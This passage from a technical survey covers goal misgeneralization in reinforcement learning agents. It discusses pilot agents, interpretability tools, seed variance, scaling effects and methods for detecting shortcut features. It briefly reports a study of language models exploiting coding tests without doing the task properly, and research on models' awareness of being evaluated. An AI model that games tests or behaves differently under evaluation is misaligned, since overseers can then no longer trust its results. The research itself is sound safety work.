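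They consider finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main difficulty, and they did not know how to automate this. The Atari variations also depend on people, because someone has to find the relevant memory cell and think of a reason to change it. Blüml and colleagues warn that if their collection becomes popular, developers may train agents that cope only with its particular changes. Even in a game as simple as Pong, nobody seems to have known that agents track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball until *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduced agents whose decisions people could inspect.

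## Interpreting pilot agents to find the features they track

A perturbation test can confirm a suspicion, but someone has to have the suspicion first. One place to look for it is inside the agent's network. Before paying for the full training run, a designer could study a *pilot agent*, which is a smaller or shorter-trained agent, and use what it has learned to decide what to vary:

1. Train a pilot agent on the levels planned for the full run.
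2. Look inside its network for features that drive its actions.
3. Turn each feature into an environment factor. If the pilot's moves in CoinRun depend on the wall at the end of the level, for instance, the factor is the coin's distance from that wall.
4. Randomize the factor.
5. Retrain the agent and test it again.

No published study appears to have run this whole loop. Several have done parts of it, mostly step 2. The closest is the Pong study in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where Delfosse and colleagues found a proxy, confirmed it, corrected it and tested the retrained agents, though the correction didn't involve randomizing anything.

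### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move their paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained *concept-bottleneck* agents to play it. Everything such an agent uses to choose an action must pass through a set of quantities that people can name. The agent works in stages:

- An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and other properties.
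- Fixed formulas compute relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
- A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers.
- After training, an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

Anyone can then see why the agent made a particular move. In a skiing game, one tree sensibly steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

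This strategy works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue. Launching the ball from random positions would not have removed the correlation, because the opponent follows the ball everywhere, much as the expert bot always followed the right order of spheres.

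The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The concept-bottleneck agents dropped to about the level of random play. So did ordinary agents trained on the screen image, which suggests that they relied on the same proxy.

To correct the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that the concept-bottleneck agents receive. The resulting agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. In a separate experiment, agents that earned extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball didn't rely on the opponent either.

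Removing an object from the input is easy when the input is a list of objects. If the agent learns from the screen, a designer could instead hide the opponent in a random share of the training games. The agent could still use the opponent's position when that helps, for example by aiming the ball away from the opponent.

A concept bottleneck can reveal only proxies that can be described with its listed concepts. An agent that learns from the screen might follow a pattern in the background, but a concept-bottleneck agent can't unless someone has listed that pattern as a concept.

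### Why the importance maps looked sensible

*Importance maps*, also called saliency maps, highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. A common method, from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the policy changes. For ordinary Pong agents, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball.

The highlighted objects look like the ones a good player would watch, but the map shows only which objects matter, not how the agent uses them. It would highlight the opponent both for an agent that copies the opponent's height and for one that aims away from the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents in a version of Pong where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which makes its height a misleading cue. They argue that the results from their two altered versions cast serious doubt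 on explanations based on such maps.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on importance maps in 11 reinforcement learning papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the games with Toybox. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents aim at tunnels. If agents did aim at tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the gap and stayed about as strong when the bricks were shifted sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so its strength depended on where the gap was.

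In Amidar, enemies seemed to stand out more when they were close to the player. Measured over 1,000 frames, the relationship was weak at best, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

The maps of Amidar also highlighted the displayed score, often as strongly as the player's character. The researchers tried freezing the score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, so the agent evidently relied on the score. But the highlight hardly changed, and its small variations had little to do with how much reward the agent lost. The maps identified a real dependence but didn't show what the agent used the score for.

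These three case studies cover one kind of agent in two games, so they can't establish how often such explanations fail, but they do show why an explanation needs a separate test. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating the explanation as a prediction about behaviour. For example, "the agent copies the opponent's height, so its paddle will stop when the opponent stops" is easier to refute than "the agent attends to the opponent." A feature found inside a network is only a candidate proxy until it has been tested in the same way.

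### Editing a network from the inside

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from an image to an action. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese had always been in a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze.

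The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting that it would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, including that from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the model accounted for walking distance. The agent therefore seems to pursue both goals, with nearby cheese drawing it away from the corner.

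A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 whose activations were highest where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in a second maze. The agent's preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

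The researchers could also steer the agent by raising just one of 32,768 activations, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. To measure this, they averaged the probability of each correct step along the path to a chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways to track the cheese.

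These channels track the intended goal. A designer looking for proxies would need to find the part of the network that draws the agent to the top right corner, which Mini and colleagues did not isolate. The steering experiments gave a hint of it, because the edits worked less well for squares far from the route to that corner.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, searched a CoinRun agent more broadly. They calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the critic's estimate of future reward. If $a$ is the layer's activations for an image and $F$ is the rest of the network, the contributions are

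$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The integral measures how sensitive the estimate is to each activation as all of them grow from zero to their actual values. The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole estimate apart from a fixed baseline. Another algorithm then grouped activations that contributed together, and the researchers named the groups by looking at images that activated them strongly. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others.

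To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use it. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of 10,000 levels, while other failures stayed about the same. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network raised deaths to 32.20%, so the edited agent could evidently still detect many buzzsaws by other means.

An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores a feature. Changing the environment is a better test because it removes the information from every part of the network.

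### What the coin feature leaves open

In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a designer can't conclude that the agent is pursuing the coin just because its network has a coin feature that raises the critic's estimate. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. These are two values of $w$ in the earlier equation for $\hat{R}$, and they give the same estimate on every ordinary level.

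The coin feature also responded strongly to a marker in the image when the marker indicated that the agent was moving right at full speed. Hilton and colleagues mention this as an example of a feature that detects unrelated things in different parts of the image. The combination of coin and rightward movement might be worth testing, since other CoinRun agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but Hilton and colleagues report no test with a displaced coin.

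Hilton and colleagues also chose these features by their effect on the critic. Langosco and colleagues later found that an agent's critic and policy had learned different proxies, so a designer should look for features that affect the policy too.

### Why a narrowly trained pilot is hard to read

Hilton and colleagues found that they could interpret the network only after it had trained on many different levels. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. An agent that sees little variety can succeed by memorizing, so it doesn't need to develop general features.

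To test this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features they could interpret. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
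| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorize how many steps remained until the end. The interpretability ratings were subjective, though, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

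If a pilot agent's features are hardest to interpret where the training levels lack variety, the pilot-agent loop has a problem, because the designer is looking for a factor that those levels fail to vary. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects, and Hilton and colleagues could interpret features for objects. But it has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features for those seemed to be mostly memorized arrangements of colour.

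A designer could reduce the problem by randomizing all the listed factors widely in the pilot's training, which would leave only the unlisted ones hard to interpret. This may not always help. Hilton and colleagues trained on randomly generated images of CoinRun's objects, but one of their methods of visualizing features did not improve. They suspect this is because the game requires little visual skill, however varied its images are.

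Hilton and colleagues ask whether unreadable features indicate that an agent will fail to generalize in particular ways. If they do, a designer could add variety at the level of abstraction where those features occur, even without knowing which proxy is involved.

Concept bottlenecks are another way around the problem. The Pong agents trained on a single game with no random levels, but people could still understand their decisions because the inputs already had names.

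### Sparse autoencoders and probes

More recent work often uses *sparse autoencoders*. A network usually represents more things than it has activations, so it spreads each one over many activations and few of them mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $x$ as a combination of features from a large dictionary, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$. Its training minimizes

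$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i \ge 0$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Ideally, each remaining feature then stands for one thing.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a small agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the agent has to infer the rule from which moves the game rejects. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the rules, and it succeeded about half the time. Features that were at least 80% precise covered every decision about buckets and 78.5% of those about shapes.

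However, these concepts describe the agent's choices, and Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to predict those choices, so a good match is less surprising. They also don't report editing the features, so the match doesn't establish that the agent uses them to choose its actions.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did make such edits, to robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction. Such policies usually learn from demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. They matched features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "the gripper will close next", and kept only the matches that also held on new episodes. They then held a feature at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion in one policy, this raised the share of steps in the expected direction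 from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of the same strength did not steer the arm.

Swann and colleagues had earlier concluded that at most one in ten features in such policies was general, while the rest responded to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged over the whole image and instruction before fitting the autoencoder. The disagreement matters for the pilot-agent loop because a designer can't easily turn a memorized scene into a factor to vary. A fixed list of concepts also limits the search, since a feature that tracks an unexpected proxy would go unnamed.

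Another approach is to look for features that distinguish success from failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tries this with a sparse autoencoder trained on 500 robot runs. The approach can't expose a proxy that never fails in the available levels, and it can misidentify the cause of a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that often pulled a book straight out from under another because the background was white. Classifiers trained to tell failed states from successful ones pointed to the stacked book. A different method traced the failures to demonstrations that paired a white background with that movement, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. This comes close to the full loop, but it starts from the training data rather than the network's features.

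A *probe* is a simpler tool, usually a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probe may compute that quantity itself, even if the network doesn't represent it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to look for planned moves in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. As a control, it trains the same kind of probe on the agent's raw observations. If the control probes do just as well, the original probes' success isn't evidence that the agent represents a plan.

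Signs of a proxy may also appear before the proxy affects behaviour, which would help anyone studying a pilot trained for less time. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write code in environments where they could pass the tests without doing the task properly. They measured whether a model could judge correctness, predict what the tests would accept and reason about the gap between the two. One of their scores predicted when exploitation would begin and how severe it would become, even while exploitation was still rare.

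### Turning a feature into a factor

To test a feature, a designer has to find a change to the environment that separates it from the intended goal. Even when the feature is known, the right change isn't always obvious. The table lists some possible changes for the agents above.

| Finding inside the agent | Possible factor to randomize |
|---|---|
| A Pong agent compares the heights of the two paddles | Whether the opponent is visible, or how closely it follows the ball |
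| An Amidar agent's choices depend on the displayed score | The number shown, with the reward unchanged |
| A CoinRun critic responds to both coins and long walls | The coin's distance from the end wall |
| A maze agent's channels follow the cheese | The cheese's colour and shape, in case the agent follows only one of them |

Randomizing the opponent's colour in Pong would relate to the same object but leave its height as useful as before.

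After retraining, the designer would need to repeat the tests and also inspect the new agent. If the diversity hypothesis holds, this inspection should be easier at the level of abstraction the designer has just varied.

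## Whether a pilot agent's proxies predict those of the final agent

The pilot-agent loop assumes that a proxy found in a pilot will also appear in the final agent. But the two agents are trained separately from different random seeds, and the final agent usually trains for longer and may have a larger network. Each of these differences can change what an agent learns to pursue.

### A hundred runs of the same experiment

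A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In reinforcement learning, it typically determines the network's initial weights and the levels the agent trains on. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measured how much the seed matters. It started from the experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

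They first found that in the original test, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from not seeing the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with pure colours and 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents.

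In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, then played the same 1,000 new levels, which contained a red line and a yellow gem. The researchers recorded how often each agent reached each object first. They counted 80% as a full preference, because an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time. They also recorded how many steps the agents took, to check that the agents were still competent. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent.

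Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents went for the line and others for the gem, mostly without losing any skill. The agents had learned different things, but most of the difference didn't show in the test with the red line. A designer who ran only that test on ten such pilots might have concluded that this training reliably produces agents that seek yellow.

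### Colour channels

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels. An agent that uses the green channel can detect a green line just as well, and may go for it as if it were following shape. An agent that uses the red channel goes for the yellow gem, because a green line contains no red.

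The mazes' background textures contained unequal amounts of each colour, which probably made some colour channels more useful than others. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the colour channel explains much of that variation but not all of it. Agents trained to reach a red line, which appears in only one channel, should have had no such choice between channels. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

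The colour channels also affect how a designer should respond to a pilot. Suppose the intended goal is to reach lines, and the designer sees a pilot agent chase a yellow gem. The designer would need to add training levels with lines that appear in different channels, along with gems that earn no reward. Adding only red lines would not be enough, because yellow and red lines both appear in the red channel.

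Simplifying the environment's background saved a great deal of computing time, but it also changed how often each preference appeared. The preferences of a pilot agent trained in a simplified environment may therefore not predict those of the final agent.

### Outliers among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when each object was a line that appeared in only one channel. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel.

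The researchers searched for unusual agents with clustering and outlier-detection tools, so some of these findings may be flukes. They dismiss one such finding, an agent that seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, because its preferences were all close to 50%. A behavior seen in one of 512 agents could also plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

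They attribute the variation to *underspecification*, meaning that several solutions fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues described this in 2022 in several areas of machine learning. Retraining a model with a new seed could change its performance on unfamiliar data without changing its ordinary test score. Sellam and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2021, including outliers on a test of gender bias.

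*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that small language models trained from four different seeds developed very similar large-scale internal structure. The paper did not closely investigate the remaining differences, which could easily include a choice between two equally useful cues.

### How many pilots a designer needs

If a proxy appears in a share $p$ of training runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ pilots has it is

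$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| How often the proxy appears | Chance that ten pilots include it | Pilots needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 run in 10 | 65% | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 10% | 299 |
| 1 run in 512 | 2% | 1,533 |

These figures assume that the designer's tests always expose a proxy when a pilot has it. If the tests expose it only half the time, the chance that ten pilots reveal a proxy that each has a 10% chance of having falls from 65% to 40%.

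If the final run differs from the pilots only in its seed, a proxy that is rare among pilots should also be rare among final agents. When each run has probability $p$ of producing a particular proxy, the chance that the final agent has it and none of the $n$ pilots did is $p(1-p)^n$. With ten pilots, this is at most about 3.5% for any $p$.

Rare proxies can add up, though. Suppose every agent learns exactly one proxy, and 50 of the possible proxies each appear in 1% of runs. The chance that the final agent has one of those 50 and that no pilot had the same one is

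$$50 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 45\%.$$

The pilots' proxies give a rough estimate of the chance that the next agent will have a new one. If four out of ten pilots each have a proxy that no other pilot shares, that chance is roughly 40%. If all ten have the same proxy, a new one is less likely.

### Longer training can replace an early goal

A pilot that trains for less time may be at an earlier stage of learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, about 60% of the levels had the cheese on a random square and the rest had it in the top left corner. The agent's behaviour went through these stages:

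1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time and gave way to the next quite suddenly. A pilot stopped at the second stage would have shown the corner proxy, even though most of its levels had randomly placed cheese. A longer run on the same levels removed the proxy. The stages also varied between runs. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents in each of 12 settings, and in two of them no agent went through the second stage.

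They explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. A simple policy with higher regret can win early in training, and a more complex policy with lower regret takes over once there is enough data. In their idealized theory, the switch happens after $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Here $\delta G$ is the difference in regret between the two policies and $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity, which is roughly how finely the network's weights have to be tuned to produce each policy. Complexity estimates averaged 126 for the second stage and 329 for the third, a difference of about 200. The formula puts the switch at about 250,000 episodes if the regret difference is 0.01, and at about 3 million if it is 0.001.

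These numbers are only an illustration, because Elliott and colleagues have not established how closely ordinary training follows the theory. But the formula suggests when a pilot's proxy is likely to last. If the two policies differ only in distinguishing levels, making those levels ten times rarer reduces $\delta G$ tenfold and delays the switch. With no such levels, $\delta G$ is zero and the switch never happens. Consistent with this, agents trained only with cheese in the corner kept the corner as their goal.

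Shah and colleagues saw an agent's early goal change in a different game, where the agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy leaves some standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when there were plenty of trees. Someone who studied the agent at its first peak in reward would have seen it chop as fast as it could.

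A short pilot can also miss a proxy that develops later. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an image classifier that began by labelling every bird as a land bird, because most of its training pictures showed land birds. The paper's method for detecting shortcuts could not find a shortcut that the network learned after another one. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that, in language models trained by reinforcement learning, reliance on irrelevant features in maths problems rose and fell between checkpoints, and generally fell as the models' reasoning steps had more influence on their answers.

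Some goals learned early in training persist. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents first learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, and many then trained for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. These agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. A pilot that covers only the first stage of a longer training process may therefore still provide some information about the final agent.

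### Larger models can learn different rules

A larger network can represent things that a small pilot cannot. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained language models of different sizes to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each size. The training questions fit both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. For example, both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The test used sentences where the two rules give different answers, so always applying the correct rule would score 100% and always applying the shortcut would score 0%.

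Models with three layers clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A designer who had used the three-layer models as pilots could not have told from their scores that some six-layer models would follow the shortcut every time.

In another experiment, the models learned to add numbers and then had to add longer ones. Single-layer models performed perfectly on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but none could add longer ones. With three layers, some seeds suddenly succeeded while most still failed, and success became more common as the models grew. A designer who trains only one pilot at each size therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

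Even a feature that both models represent may differ in location or strength. One example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models and concluded that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size, but excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen among 11 models from three families and found no such regularity. In two of the families, the signal was strongest in later layers of the small models and in earlier layers of the large ones. Someone who looked for a pilot's feature at the same depth in the final agent could therefore miss it.

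### What pilots can still reveal

A proxy found in a pilot is one the final agent might also learn, because the training levels allowed the pilot to learn it. If the final agent would have abandoned that proxy anyway, randomizing the factor takes some effort and training time but is otherwise mostly harmless. Training several pilots with different seeds gives a list of such proxies and shows which are common.

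Common proxies may also be the easiest to predict. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, conjectures that an agent tends to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because more settings of the network's weights produce that goal. For one simple kind of classifier, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the correct answer is as strong as possible. In such a case, a pilot agent would reliably predict the final agent's proxy. But simplicity doesn't predict whether an agent will use the red or the green channel, since neither is obviously simpler.

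Pilots can also help a designer compare training setups, even if the pilots differ from the final agent. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured their errors on six tests. The datasets that gave lower errors in models with 57 million parameters mostly did the same in models with 760 million parameters, which took 175 times more computation to train. On some tests this held even when the small models did no better than guessing. When the small models were trained with 370 times less computation than the large ones, their errors were a poor guide to which datasets were better for the large models on two of the six tests.

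This suggests training pilots with and without randomizing a factor and comparing the results, rather than assuming that the final agent will share a pilot's features. But Khaddaj and colleagues measured errors, not goals, and small and large models agreed about individual examples more closely on some tests than on others. A designer would need to compare the pilots on distinguishing levels rather than by their average return.

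The goal-generalization experiments offer more direct evidence that short runs can predict longer ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* gives each colour and shape a value, and simulates how training on a goal raises the values of its features. When fitted to agents trained on one goal, this model predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. However, all of these agents had the same kind of network, and the researchers trained only one seed for each sequence of goals. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but colour seemed to matter more in the study of yellow lines and gems, so the predictions may not carry over even to a similar game.

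Pilots are most useful if they differ from one another in the same ways that the final run will differ from them. A designer could train several seeds and a few larger networks, saving checkpoints throughout each run. Saving checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, and they show whether the agent's reliance on a proxy is growing or fading. The designer could then test early checkpoints of the full run for every proxy on the list, while there is still time to change the training levels.

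## Automated discovery of candidate proxies in training data

A designer can also look for candidate proxies in the training data before training the final model. Several methods do this without needing a person to list candidates, although most train a preliminary model that takes little compute.

Methods for automatically discovering candidate proxies come mainly from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label from an input. The pill maze fits this form if each training level counts as one example, with a picture of the maze as the input and the pill's side as the label. A classifier could then predict the label from the pill or from the floor.

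### Mistakes of a preliminary model

Waterbirds is a common test for such methods. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a proxy for the kind of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

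Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, find the unusual pictures through a classifier's mistakes:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an *error set* $E$.
3. Train a second classifier with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times.

If $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on one example, the second classifier minimizes

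$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y).$$

This works because a classifier with little training tends to learn the background first, so it misclassifies waterbirds on land. The error set contained 87.5% of these images. They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. These figures imply that the error set had roughly 260 images, few enough for a person to look through.

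Liu and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, from 72.6% with ordinary training. A method that used background labels for every training picture reached 91.4%. Across four image and text datasets, Liu and colleagues' method closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and training with group labels.

The error set contained waterbirds on water as well as birds on the wrong background. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common there as in the training data, probably because waterbirds are fairly rare overall. Removing those pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so they were useful for training, but they would distract a person looking through the set for a proxy.

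The results also depended on some knowledge of the proxy. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as $\lambda$ and the stopping time by checking worst-group accuracy on a separate set of pictures with labelled backgrounds. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. As few as 119 labelled pictures were enough, but somebody had to know to label the background.

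Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a preliminary model to divide the data into groups. Their method then compares the groups, as the method of Peters and colleagues does with groups it is given.

Suppose the floor matches the pill's side in 90% of the training mazes, and a preliminary classifier predicts the side from the floor alone. The algorithm gives each maze a probability of belonging to group 1 or group 2, then adjusts these probabilities so that the classifier's cue works as differently as possible in the two groups. The matched mazes end up in group 1, where the pill is always on the left when the floor is sand, and the mismatched ones end up in group 2, where it is always on the right.

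A new model then trains under the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is what the model extracts from the picture $x$, $h$ is any value it can take, $y$ is the label, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the groups. A model that extracts the floor type violates this condition badly. One that extracts the pill's side satisfies it.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Ordinary training scored 72.6% in the other study, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Most of the birds on the wrong background fell into the same group, which a designer could inspect like an error set. The method worked better with a preliminary model that had not finished training, probably because such a model relies more on the background.

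Both methods need training examples where the proxy fails. If the floor matches the pill in every training maze, a classifier that relies on the floor makes no mistakes, so its error set is empty and no split can separate matched from mismatched mazes. Prioritized level replay has the same limitation.

### Why data alone can't identify the intended feature

The methods also assume that the preliminary model relies on the proxy. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, but they flipped it at random in 25% of the images. Colour matched the label in about 85% of the training images, making it a better predictor than shape, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 13.8% on the test images, and environment inference scored 68.4%. Because of the flipped labels, a model that identified every shape correctly would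 be expected to score only 75%.

When fewer than 10% of the labels were flipped, shape became the better predictor, so the preliminary model learned shape. Environment inference then did badly because it treats whatever the preliminary model uses as the proxy.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that refining the algorithm cannot remove the need for such an assumption. Their example mixes images from two sources in equal parts, with no record of each image's source. The table shows two ways to produce the data.

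| | Shape determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% in both sources | 80% in one source, 70% in the other |
| Colour matches the label | 80% in one source, 90% in the other | 85% in both sources |

After mixing, shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency under both processes. For instance, shape and colour both match the label in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of the images. An algorithm that receives only images and labels therefore can't determine which feature to rely on, however many examples it has. If it also received the source of each image, it could check which feature's accuracy stays the same across sources.

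The theorem extends this to mixed data in general. For any process that produces the data, there is another that would produce the same data with a different set of stable features. This can happen even when the two features aren't equally predictive, as in the example with 75% and 85%.

Lin and colleagues also built both kinds of dataset and measured accuracy on test images where the unstable feature was misleading.

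| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant training with known sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference looked like a solution on the original task because colour happened to be the wrong answer there.

The missing information doesn't have to be a perfect record of sources. Lin and colleagues use anything recorded alongside each example, such as its time or place, which they call $Z$. Their algorithm learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to sort the examples into groups. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ for the stable features and $X_s$ for any one unstable feature. The method needs

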